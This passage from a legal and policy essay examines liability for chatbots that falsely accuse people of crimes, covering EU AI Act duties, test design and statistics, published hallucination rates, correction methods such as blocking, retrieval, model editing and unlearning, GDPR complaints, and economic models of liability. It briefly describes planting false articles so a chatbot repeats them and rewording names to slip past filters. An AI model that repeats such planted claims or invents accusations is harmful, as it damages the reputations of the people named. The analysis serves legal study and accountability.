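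Article 27, which had no counterpart in the 2021 draft, requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe who could be affected, the specific risks, how people will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong. This assessment resembles the Greek one and also falls on the organisation that uses the system.

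Articles 53 and 55, also absent from the 2021 draft, apply to makers of general-purpose models. Article 53 requires them to document how they trained and tested a model and the results of its evaluation, but sets no pass mark. Article 55 adds duties for makers of the most powerful models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These makers must evaluate their models, including with tests designed to provoke failures, and assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm to the EU's market or society.

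| Duty | Who has it | In the 2021 draft? | Does it reach an ordinary chatbot? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management and testing (Article 9) | Manufacturers of high-risk systems | Yes | No | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Manufacturers of high-risk systems | Yes | No | In practice, the same dates |
| Fundamental rights assessment (Article 27) | Some deployers of high-risk systems | No | No | 2 December 2027 |
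| Documentation of training and testing (Article 53) | Makers of general-purpose models | No | Yes, through its model | 2 August 2025 |
| Assessment of systemic risks (Article 55) | Makers of the most powerful models | No | Yes, if its model is powerful enough | 2 August 2025 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the later dates for the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A high-risk system released before its date can generally stay on the market without meeting the new requirements until the manufacturer significantly changes its design. The law firm CMS confirms the date for general-purpose models. White & Case adds that the 2026 amendments let the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those models, also supervise certain AI systems that companies build on their own models.

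Only the last two duties therefore concern the accountant's chatbot, and neither clearly requires a test for invented convictions. A false sentence about one person is hardly a systemic risk, though a tendency to defame thousands of people might be. Under the voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, every signatory must examine four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, so a company could add false accusations to its list, but only if it judged them serious enough.

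The man with the medicine is in a similar position because he asked a general chatbot. If a company sells a chatbot specifically to recommend treatment, the chatbot may be a medical device, and the high-risk duties could then apply from August 2028.

The 2026 amendments contain a rule that a legislature could copy for false accusations. It forbids companies from marketing an AI system that can generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The rule covers general-purpose systems as well as high-risk ones, and a company can hardly demonstrate that its safeguards work without testing them. The requirement that the result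 be "reproducible" would be a problem in a rule on invented convictions, because false statements often vary from one attempt to the next, as in *Walters v. OpenAI*.

### What to test

An assessment of false accusations would start with questions about named people. Some should be neutral, such as "Who is this accountant?", and others should contain a false assumption, such as "What was she convicted of?" The manufacturer would ask each question several times, in several languages, and with web search on and off. It would also count accusations separately from harmless errors, because a model that gets many birthdays wrong but never invents a crime is less dangerous to reputations than one that rarely gets birthdays wrong but does invent crimes.

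The assessment then needs an error rate, which depends on what the manufacturer counts. Suppose the manufacturer asks the model 1,000 questions. The model declines 600 and answers 400, and 40 of those answers contain a false claim. The error rate is 4% of questions but 10% of answers. A model that declined every question would make no errors but would be useless, so the assessment should also report refusals.

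The assessor also has to know which statements are true. Kretschmer and colleagues make this point about training data, which nobody can certify as free of errors without knowing what is correct. A claim about a president is easy to check, but criminal records are confidential in many countries, and no public register lists people without convictions. To test for false accusations, the manufacturer could recruit volunteers who can prove that they have no record. It could also invent names, since any accusation against a fictitious person is false, although the model may respond differently to a name that resembles none in its training data.

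The manufacturer should set the threshold before it sees the results, as Article 9 requires for high-risk systems. Otherwise it can call whatever rate it measures acceptable. If the model fails, the manufacturer adds a safeguard and repeats the test with new names. Passing with the old names would show only that the model now handles those people correctly.

### A clean test before a thousand accusations

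Suppose users ask a chatbot 10 million questions a year about private individuals, and one answer in 10,000 falsely accuses someone of a crime. The chatbot makes 1,000 false accusations a year, even though 99.99% of its answers contain none. If readers believe and act on one accusation in ten, 100 people lose a job, a client or a friend. A safeguard that stops 80% of the accusations would still leave 20 people with such a loss.

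The company might well test this chatbot, find no false accusations and release it. If the company asks one question about each of 1,000 people, the chance that no answer contains a false accusation is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Finding none would still be statistically consistent with a true rate of up to about three in 1,000, which would mean 30,000 false accusations a year. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need to ask about 30,000 questions without getting a single false accusation.

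This assumes that everyone faces the same risk, but the risk is probably concentrated on people who write or lecture about wrongdoing, like the law professor Mark Lemley, whom ChatGPT falsely accused. A florist may face almost no risk, even if her name is rare.

Now suppose that the chatbot accuses one person in 10,000 every time someone asks about them, and never accuses anyone else. If users ask about everyone equally often, the overall rate is the same as before. But asking about each of the 1,000 people a hundred times no longer helps. The company collects 100,000 answers and still has a 90% chance of finding no accusations, because it probably hasn't asked about anyone at risk.

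| Test | Who is at risk | Chance of finding no accusation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random people, one question each | Everyone equally | 90% |
| 30,000 random people, one question each | Everyone equally | 5% |
| 1,000 random people, 100 questions each | One person in 10,000 | 90% |
| 1,000 people who write or lecture about crime, one question each | One person in 100 within this group | Less than 0.01% |

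The last test finds the problem with the least effort, but the company has to think about who is likely to be accused. Kretschmer and colleagues raise the same difficulty about human oversight, where even a representative sample can miss rare failures. A sample deliberately weighted toward people likely to be accused is better for finding false accusations, but it can't give the error rate for the whole population, so the company also needs a random sample.

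Even a well-chosen sample misses people. If the accountant gave her first lecture on fraud a month after the test, the web pages that the chatbot retrieves about her did not yet exist. Kretschmer and colleagues use the term "concept drift" for changes in the facts after the manufacturer has built the system. An assessment before release can therefore reduce the number of victims but cannot identify all of them.

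### Measured error rates

Some manufacturers already measure how often their models make false claims about people. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, a report released with the models in April 2025, OpenAI gave results on PersonQA, its own set of questions on publicly available facts about people. The hallucination rate was 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, so it made more true claims as well as more false ones. The o3 model answered 59% of the questions correctly, compared with 47% for o1.

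OpenAI's explanation of why language models hallucinate, published in September 2025, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini, a newer small model, was wrong on 26% and declined 52%, while its share of correct answers was slightly lower, at 22% against 24%. A ranking by correct answers would have put o4-mini first, although it was the worse model for the accountant. The comparison also suggests that a manufacturer can prevent many false statements by making a model decline more often, without adding to its factual knowledge.

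In a study published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put questions about the news to four finished products, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists judged about 3,000 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, most often with the sources, and major accuracy problems in 20%. Oumi's 9% error rate for Google's AI search summaries is much lower, but the two studies used different questions and definitions of error.

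These figures can't be used to estimate how likely a chatbot is to accuse the accountant. PersonQA uses facts that OpenAI could find in public sources, so it provides little evidence about people with almost no public record. SimpleQA is deliberately difficult, and its questions are not a sample of what people normally ask. All of these tests count a wrong date as an error, though it may harm nobody. The tests are good evidence that manufacturers can measure factual error cheaply and in public, and that models differ enough for the results to guide design. The rates themselves are out of date because newer models have replaced those tested in 2025.

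### Do companies carry out required assessments?

The best evidence on mandatory assessments comes from hiring software. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated tools to select staff to get an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give job applicants.

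This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer ignored the law or isn't covered by it. The city agency responsible for the law did little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

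Audits can improve products, however. In 2018 the Gender Shades study tested software that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold for classifying people's gender from photographs, and published each company's error rates. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies had released new versions, whose error rates for darker-skinned women were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for the same group. No law required this audit. The researchers were independent, used the same test for every company and published the results, so each company had a public failure to correct.

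The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that publicity probably contributed to the improvement, but the three companies might have improved their products anyway. False accusations are also harder to audit than photographs, because auditors need many real people whose records they can verify.

OpenAI found that o3's hallucination rate on questions about people was twice that of its predecessor, and it published the result the day it released the model. The release may have been reasonable, since o3 was better at many other tasks. But a rule that required only an assessment would have changed nothing. The assessment would have mattered if the law had set a maximum hallucination rate, or if OpenAI had expected to pay for the additional errors.

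### Should a good assessment protect the company?

Under a presumption of fault, a company could use its assessment as evidence that it was careful. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which the governor signed in May 2024, went further. It required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A court would presume that a company had taken reasonable care if it complied with the bill's detailed duties, which for deployers included impact assessments. The presumption in the 2023 proposal instead favours the injured person.

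The bill would not have affected the accountant's claim, because it covered discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and only the state's attorney general could enforce it. It also excluded most chatbots that only provide information, as long as their terms of use prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 and have since replaced it, so it is more useful as an example of how to design such a presumption than as evidence of how one works.

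The main argument for protecting companies that carry out a thorough assessment is that they may otherwise avoid testing, since discovery can expose bad results only if a company has run the tests. This argument is weaker where the law already presumes fault, because missing records then hurt the company.

Courts might give a company credit for its assessment even if its product still makes false statements. Suppose the company tests its system on 1,000 randomly chosen people, finds no false accusations and meets its own threshold. If the court presumes that the company took care, the accountant must show that a careful company would also have tested people who lecture about crime. To do that, she would need the expert evidence and internal documents that a presumption in her favour was meant to make unnecessary.

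EU law offers only limited protection of this kind. A company that follows an officially recognised technical standard for high-risk AI is presumed to have met the corresponding requirements of the AI Act. The 2026 amending regulation notes that the Act's codes of practice, including the one for general-purpose models, do not create this presumption. The presumption concerns a company's duties under the Act, so it does not settle whether the company owes damages to someone its system has harmed.

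Kretschmer and colleagues, four academics in law, management and economics, would rely mainly on liability and replace most of the Act's high-risk rules. They argue that rules set in advance encourage companies to "game the system". A manufacturer can avoid a list of high-risk uses by presenting its product as something else, and no legislature can foresee every use of a general-purpose model. They also considered some of the draft Act's requirements impossible to meet, such as training data that is complete and free of errors. The final Act requires such data only "to the best extent possible". In their view, a company that expects to pay for harmful results has a reason to find out what data its model uses and how to retrain it.

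One proposal would divide liability by how the company supplies the system and where the problem in the data comes from. A company can release a system once and leave it largely unchanged, like software that reads number plates at a car park, or update it continuously, like a chatbot. The data problem can come from outside circumstances, such as missing or outdated information, or from people who deliberately manipulate the system.

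| Source of the problem | Released once | Updated continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or outdated data | Developer liable | Developer liable |
| Deliberate manipulation | Deployer liable | Developer and deployer jointly liable |

If the chatbot invented the accountant's conviction because it had little information about her, the developer would be liable. If a competitor had planted false articles about her so that an airline's chatbot would repeat them, the developer and the airline would be jointly liable. Under this proposal, developers would escape liability only if they had disclosed enough about their inputs, so a confidential assessment would not protect them.

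Their scheme identifies who should pay but does not settle whether liability should depend on fault or who has the burden of proof, both of which the accountant needs to know. They also accept that a heavy burden on developers could favour large companies, which can bear the legal risk more easily, and slow the development of new uses. They offer no measurements of how liability has affected the accuracy of AI systems, so the claim that liability would work better than rules set in advance rests on economic reasoning.

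That reasoning has an exception. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability gives companies too little reason to take care if they can escape lawsuits or can't pay for all the harm they cause. False accusations fit the first condition closely. If only five of the 100 victims in the earlier example ever discover why they lost a job or a client, the company pays for at most 5% of the harm, even under strict liability. Testing before release could also prevent some of the harm to the other 95. Liability would probably give the company a stronger reason to prevent errors like the one in the medicine example, because an overdose is hard to overlook and the man has a record of the answer.

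However, Shavell's argument favors regulation only if regulators know enough about the risk to set sensible rules. A regulator in 2026 could reasonably require tests for invented criminal convictions and wrong drug doses, because both errors are well documented. It could not list every harmful kind of false statement in advance, so liability would still be needed for the rest.

A legislature that wanted companies to test honestly could protect them only against claims over the kinds of error they had tested for. The company would have to use a sample that included people at particular risk, meet a threshold set by a regulator, and publish the results. The company in the accountant's case had tested only a random sample of people, so it would get no protection against her claim. If it had also tested 1,000 people who write or lecture about crime, and met the threshold, she would have to prove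 it had been careless in some other way.

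## Can a company correct false statements after release?

One way to establish liability would be to show that the company did too little after somebody complained. Tests before release will miss some of a chatbot's false accusations, so a company also needs a way to stop the ones it learns about. Kowert advised companies to issue routine patches to limit their liability, and Panagopoulou and colleagues would make continuous upgrades a legal duty. Manufacturers already have some duties after a sale, but courts and legislatures developed most of these for products that cause physical injury, and a language model is harder to repair than a car.

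### Legal duties after release

Under section 823(1) of the Civil Code, German courts require manufacturers to monitor how their products behave in use. A manufacturer must examine the complaints it receives and look for signs of danger elsewhere, such as in accident reports and technical journals. In a 1986 ruling on a fatal motorcycle accident, the Federal Court of Justice extended this duty to dangers from other companies' accessories. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's manufacturer might have to monitor how its model behaves with another company's search tool.

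A manufacturer that discovers a danger must act, but it doesn't always have to repair the product. In 2008 the Bundesgerichtshof rejected a claim that the manufacturer of hazardous nursing beds should pay for refitting them. A warning may be enough if it lets owners protect themselves, as the man with the medicine could if the company warned him in time. Warning users would do little for the accountant, who can't control what other people ask or believe, so she has a stronger argument for a correction. Section 823(1) also protects personality rights, but the leading cases on this duty concern physical danger, so a court would have to extend them to false accusations.

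The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of American law that courts may choose to follow, is narrower. Under section 10, a seller is liable for failing to warn people after the sale if a reasonable seller would have warned them. That depends on four conditions:

- The seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk of harm to people or property.
- It can identify the people to warn, and they are probably unaware of the risk.
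- It can reach them, and they can act on the warning.
- The risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

A chatbot company whose users have accounts can meet the second and third conditions more easily than a company that sells lawnmowers through shops. If it found that its chatbot had recommended ten times the safe dose of a medicine, it could search its records and message everyone who received that answer. But section 10 requires only a warning, and the accountant's lost client hardly counts as "harm to persons or property".

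Article 72 of the AI Act (Article 61 in the 2021 draft) requires manufacturers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its life. Under Article 73 (Article 62 in the draft), they must normally report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if somebody has died. Serious incidents include serious harm to health and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Neither article applies to an ordinary chatbot. Makers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents under Article 55, but a false accusation that makes an accountant lose a client probably wouldn't qualify.

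The European Union's Product Liability Directive can make companies liable for harm caused by a failure to update their software, although it does not require them to update it. Suppose a chatbot gives the correct maximum dose of a medicine at release. A year later the medicines authority halves that dose, the company does not update the chatbot, and a user follows the old figure and is injured. Under Article 11(1)(c), a manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the product probably became defective only after release. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect is due to the software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, provided that this was within the manufacturer's control.

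A manufacturer that can supply updates to its product still has control over it, and any company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can supply them. Under Article 7, a court normally judges a product as of the date it reached the market, but if the manufacturer keeps control, the court uses the date that control ends. For a chatbot on the company's own servers, that may not happen until the company shuts it down.

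The man would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective, but not that the company was slow or careless. Article 11(2) does not help the accountant, because the directive doesn't cover her loss.

### How OpenAI handles a complaint

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) summarises an inquiry by four Canadian regulators. They investigated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired, but they also considered its newer methods of correction. According to the full report, a request goes through four steps:

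1. The person describes the error and provides details, including links to the conversations in which it appeared.
2. OpenAI checks that the information relates to that person, for example through an email address or telephone number, and that the model really produces it.
3. It considers other factors, such as whether the person is a public figure.
4. It may then adjust the model through further training, block the information, or steer the model towards a web search.

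The accountant could fail at the first step because the conversation is in the business owner's account, and at the second if she has a common name. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that OpenAI does not correct or block a statement it cannot tie to the person who complained, and that the company provided no evidence of how often this happens. A fairer procedure would require the company to ask its chatbot about her even if she cannot supply a link.

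### Blocking a name or phrase

A block is software outside the model that checks each question and answer for a name or phrase on a list and stops the exchange if it finds one. The company can add a name quickly, and the block still works after the company replaces the model. The model doesn't change and may still generate the accusation, but users no longer see it.

Blocking the accountant's name would also stop potential clients from finding true information about her. It would block information about other people with the same name too, such as a surgeon in another city. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it can now block individual details about a public figure and leave the rest. The accountant would need a similar filter that blocks only statements linking her to a crime. A list of forbidden words could not do this, because blocking "fraud" would also block accurate descriptions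 of her lectures on fraud detection. The filter would have to assess the meaning of each answer, and it would sometimes make mistakes.

The accusation can also return in a form that the filter misses. A user might misspell her name, write it in another alphabet or use the name she had before she married. He might also ask about "the accountant who spoke at last month's fraud conference" without naming her. If the answer doesn't name her either, a filter based on her name won't catch it.

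### Adding sources

A company can also make the model search for documents before it answers, which seems to reduce false statements. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5-thinking, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada cites, the hallucination rate for biographies was 3.7% without web access and 1.0% with it. The tests concerned notable people, so the rates could be higher for someone with little public record.

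OpenAI also said that after a correction request, it can prompt the model to search the web whenever someone asks about the person concerned. The federal commissioner accepted that this and OpenAI's other measures gave people an adequate way to correct false output. The commissioner relied largely on OpenAI's description of its measures, so the conclusion is weak evidence that accusations do not reappear after a correction.

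Searching works best when a reliable page contains the answer. A page may give Schrems's date of birth, but probably no page states that the accountant has never committed fraud. The model may also misread its sources, as when Google's overviews contained accusations against the Munich publisher that appeared on none of the linked pages. And the search does not always run, so the uncorrected model may still answer some questions without it. A safeguard that blocks unsourced statements about convictions would protect the accountant better, if it required the source to refer clearly to her.

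### Editing or retraining the model

Editing methods change a small part of a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. Researchers had reported success rates of about 96%. But *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on questions that the model Llama 2 had answered wrongly, and only 38.5% of the edits succeeded.

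The difference came mainly from how researchers had measured success. In earlier tests, they gave the model the correct words one by one as it generated its answer, so an early mistake could not lead to others. They also cut the answer off once it was as long as the correct one. Yang and colleagues let the models generate and end their answers on their own, as they would for a real user. With two of the methods, the models often gave the correct answer and then continued with false information. An edited chatbot could therefore begin by clearing the accountant and go on to describe her prison sentence.

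After being edited with ROME, a widely studied method, Llama 2 answered 58.5% of the original questions correctly but only 41.1% of the reworded ones. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, average success fell to about 10%. A company that receives thousands of complaints could therefore undo earlier corrections by making new ones.

Correcting one fact may also leave related facts uncorrected. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites a test of 5,000 edits in which methods that changed the model's parameters updated fewer than half of the related facts. Supplying the new fact in the prompt worked better. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) examined questions that require two steps of reasoning. Its improved version of ROME raised accuracy by 15.5 percentage points, a relative increase of 96%, which implies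 it still answered only about 32% correctly. A chatbot might correctly deny that the accountant has a conviction, but answer "no" when somebody asks whether she may still audit companies.

Some successful edits may be superficial. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested models by editing a fact and then asking the opposite question. The models still tended to give the new answer, which suggests that the edit had linked it to certain words regardless of the question's meaning.

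*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) trained three models to reason step by step about edited facts. They scored above 80% on facts taken from ordinary text, and this newer method outperformed earlier ones on reworded and multi-step questions. An error rate of up to one in five would still be far too high for statements that accuse someone of a crime. The models that Yang and colleagues edited were much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, so their results show which failures a company should test for but do not predict how often its own edits would fail.

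The company could instead release a new model. OpenAI reported that GPT-5-thinking makes less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, so replacing a model can help many people at once. But the new model might produce a false accusation that the old one did not. If the accountant's correction was stored only in the old model's parameters, the false accusation against her could also return.

### Removing what the model learned

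Machine unlearning methods are meant to remove particular content from a model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field as still at an early stage, with basic problems in defining and measuring success. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), researchers removed content in one language and found that it could reappear when they asked about it in another. They could also recover it by adjusting the model's internal activity. They knew of no wide use of unlearning in publicly released models.

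OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it cannot currently remove one person's information from a finished model. Training spreads the influence of each text across billions of parameters, and the company has no record of which text changed which parameter. OpenAI also cannot easily find the information in its training data. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a complaint made in the Netherlands by a person about access to their data. OpenAI explained that its training data has no index of people. It searched for the person's email address, did not find it, and promised to filter verified personal data out of future training.

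Even perfect removal might not help the accountant, because the model may have invented the conviction from pages about her lectures on fraud. If the company deleted those pages, the model might stop linking her to fraud, or it might still guess with even less information about her. Training the model to decline questions about private people's criminal records would address the guessing directly.

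### The data-protection route

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have false information about them corrected. Under Article 5(1)(d), a company must keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.

noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, relied on this principle in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority. It represented Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime. But the answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons, and the age gap it gave between two of them was close to the real one.

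Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. In March 2025 noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, to restrict the use of his data in the meantime, and to fine the company.

By then ChatGPT could search the web. Dawn (2025) reported that, according to noyb, ChatGPT no longer called Holmen a murderer but the false information remained in the system. The Decoder tried ChatGPT and four other chatbots and could not reproduce the story. noyb said the story had appeared in other users' accounts too, but had not published evidence of this. Web search may therefore have solved the practical problem, but an outsider cannot tell whether the model would still generate the story without search.

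An earlier complaint, filed by noyb in Austria in April 2024, was about a false date of birth generated by ChatGPT. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that the date of birth in question was his. According to the complaint, OpenAI told him it could not stop ChatGPT from generating the wrong date.

Both complaints have moved to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed the Austrian complaint as pending in December 2025. On 24 November 2026, noyb also listed the Norwegian complaint, filed 20 months earlier, as pending, with no new entry since June 2025. The Dutch case ended sooner. The person asked OpenAI for the data in June 2023 and received a copy 16 months later, in October 2024, after the Irish regulator had intervened.

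The regulators may first have to decide whether the GDPR covers invented statements. Jansen argued in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The accountant's supposed conviction would appear factual, so on Jansen's view the GDPR would probably apply.

If it does, she may also have a claim for compensation. Article 82 of the GDPR covers both financial and other damage, and the Product Liability Directive does not affect that right. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 82 presumes the company's fault. The claimant must prove a breach of the GDPR, the damage and the causal link, and the company must then prove that it was not to blame. This is the closest current EU law comes to giving the accountant the presumption in the 2023 proposal. She would still have to prove the breach,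 and a company's AI can give a false answer even if the company took the reasonable steps that the accuracy principle requires.

### The accountant's complaint

Suppose the business owner consulted the chatbot in January. In March a friend of the accountant sees the same accusation and shows it to her. She writes to the company that day and encloses an official certificate showing that she has no convictions. The company now knows about this statement. Under Volokh's argument about notice, it could be liable in the United States for repeating the accusation, and in the EU it must correct inaccurate personal data without undue delay.

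The GDPR also gives the company one month to tell her what it has done, or up to three months if the request is complex. A month is a reasonable time to investigate the cause, but too long to leave a criminal accusation in place when the company can block it much sooner. A court could therefore set a short deadline for the temporary block and a longer one for the lasting correction. The times below are suggestions, except for the one-month deadline for a reply.

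| Time | What a careful company could do | What a court could check |
|---|---|---|
| Within a few days | Confirm her identity, question the chatbot about her, and block statements that link her to a crime | The dates of the complaint and the block |
| Within a month | Look for the cause, require a source for any conviction, and reply to her | The test results and the reasons for choosing this correction |
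| Before each new model | Repeat the tests | The results for each version |

The company should also tell the people who received the false answer. Article 19 of the GDPR requires companies to inform recipients of a correction unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person whom the data describes asks who the recipients are, the company must tell them. noyb requested that OpenAI notify the recipients in Holmen's case. If a court applied this rule to chatbot users, the accountant could find out that the business owner had read the accusation. But the company would have to search its users' private conversations, and those users could object.

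A court could not inspect the parameters to see whether the accusation had gone, so it would have to rely on tests. Suppose the chatbot accused her in 10 of 100 answers before the correction, and in none of ten answers to the same question afterwards. This is weak evidence that the correction worked, because if the error rate were still 10%, ten clean answers in a row would occur about 35% of the time. With 300 clean answers in a row, the company could be about 95% confident that the rate was below 1%.

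Even then, 300 repetitions of one question would test only one wording. The company should vary the questions as it would before release, and include some that describe her without naming her. It should also ask ordinary questions about her and other people with her name, to check that the correction hasn't removed true information. An independent expert should choose some of the questions, because a company can adjust a filter until it passes a test the company has already seen.

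If the accusation reappears, a court that requires fault would consider when and how it did. A company that blocked it in English within a day but missed a Finnish version on the third day was probably careful. A company whose chatbot repeats the same sentence six weeks later would have difficulty defending itself. So would Google if the Munich publishers sued over the overview that appeared after they had complained. The case is less clear if the accusation returns after six weeks in different words. But researchers have shown since at least 2025 that corrections can fail when the wording changes, so a company that tested only the original sentence would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the failure.

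The accountant would find it hard to prove how often the accusation had returned, because the answers appear on other people's screens. Much would therefore depend on the company's records of its tests. Even a fully effective correction in March would not recover the client she lost in January.

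## Effects on care, cost and lawful speech

In the standard economic model of liability, a company takes a precaution, such as testing an AI system or correcting its errors, if the precaution costs less than the compensation the company would otherwise expect to pay. The burden of proof affects that choice, because a company expects to pay less if injured people often fail to prove their claims.

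### When a safeguard pays for itself

Suppose a chatbot falsely accuses 100 people a year, costing each of them €10,000, or €1 million in total. A safeguard that requires a source for every statement about a conviction would cost the company €300,000 a year and prevent 60 of those losses, worth €600,000. Assume every victim sues and a careless company has to pay everyone who wins, including people the safeguard would not have protected.

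If claimants must prove fault and only 25 of the 100 succeed, the company pays €250,000 a year in damages without the safeguard. With the safeguard, it pays no damages but spends €300,000. The company therefore saves €50,000 by leaving the safeguard out, and 60 people suffer losses that the safeguard could have prevented.

Under a presumption of fault, a company without the safeguard cannot prove that it was careful, so it pays all 100 people. If it adopts the safeguard, 40 people still sue. If the company uses its records to convince the court that it was careful in 30 of those cases, it pays only the other ten people. Under strict liability, it would pay all 40.

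| Rule | Yearly cost without the safeguard | Yearly cost with the safeguard | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant must prove fault | €250,000 | €300,000 | Leave it out |
| Company must prove care | €1,000,000 | €400,000 | Use it |
| Strict liability | €1,000,000 | €700,000 | Use it |

Errors in proof can reverse these choices. If discovery allowed 35 claimants to prove fault instead of 25, the company would pay €350,000 without the safeguard, so adopting it would be cheaper. Under a presumption of fault, a well-written assessment might persuade courts to clear a careless company in 70 of the 100 cases. The company would then pay €300,000 without the safeguard, less than the €400,000 cost of being careful. Such mistakes therefore affect how many people the chatbot harms, as well as who receives compensation, as in the earlier example of 100 complaints.

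Strict liability works better for precautions that courts don't know about. Suppose the company's engineers think of a second safeguard, which would cost €100,000 and prevent half of the remaining 40 losses. It would save the company €200,000 in damages under strict liability, but only €50,000 under the presumption, where the company already wins three-quarters of those cases. Under the presumption, the company would therefore leave the safeguard out unless it expected a court to consider the omission careless.

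This analysis assumes that victims sue. If only five in every 100 victims discover the false accusation, as in the earlier example, the first safeguard saves the company €45,000 a year under the presumption and €30,000 under strict liability, far less than the safeguard costs.

### When an expert relies on the answer

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses a more elaborate model to compare manufacturer liability with liability for a professional who uses the manufacturer's AI. In the model, a doctor, lawyer or architect chooses between a safe option and a risky one, such as surgery. The risky option benefits the professional, but with probability q it causes the client harm worth H, which exceeds that benefit. The professional also loses some reputation if the client suffers harm.

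Before making a choice, a user can ask an AI system for a recommendation. If the system hallucinates, its answer is no better than a coin toss. The user can pay to check the answer, and a check exposes a hallucination with probability m. The manufacturer can spend money on accuracy, but the user cannot see how much it spends.

If the expert is liable, she checks answers whenever that is worth the cost, but the manufacturer spends nothing on accuracy. It pays no damages, and it can't charge more for an improvement that buyers cannot see. If the manufacturer is liable, it improves the system until the next improvement would cost more than it saves in damages. The saving per unit of accuracy is

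- qH/2 if the expert does not check the answer, and
- (1 − m)qH/2 if she does.

The formula divides by two because a hallucinating system recommends the risky option half the time. Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of harm is 30%, the harm is €100,000 and a check has an 80% chance of exposing a hallucination. One more percentage point of accuracy then saves the manufacturer €150 per decision if the expert does not check, but only €30 if she does. Better checking by users can therefore give the manufacturer less reason to improve its product.

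If the manufacturer is liable, an expert who uses the AI may check its output too little, because the manufacturer will pay for mistakes. But if she cares enough about her reputation, she may check too much or avoid the AI altogether.

De Chiara and colleagues find that holding the expert who uses the AI liable can give the better overall result only if checking is worthwhile and the technology is moderately accurate to begin with. Once the technology is accurate enough, holding the manufacturer liable is always better, so the best rule may change as AI improves. With no liability at all, experts use the technology carelessly and manufacturers don't invest in accuracy. Shared liability encourages some care and some investment. A rule that makes the expert liable unless she checked the answer further weakens the case for unconditional expert liability, but a court would have to verify that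 she checked, and sometimes what she found.

One of their results supports publishing error rates. If buyers could observe a system's accuracy, the manufacturer could charge more for a better product, so making the expert liable would be enough to give the manufacturer the right incentive.

These are mathematical results about a market with one manufacturer, in which both sides can pay any damages in full. In the model, the liable party pays whether or not it was careless, so the model cannot show whether fault should be presumed. It fits lawyers who cite invented cases better than it fits the business owner, who probably owes the accountant nothing and risks no reputation by believing the chatbot, and so has little reason to check. In the accountant's case, only the manufacturer's liability could improve the chatbot's answer.

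### Liability and innovation

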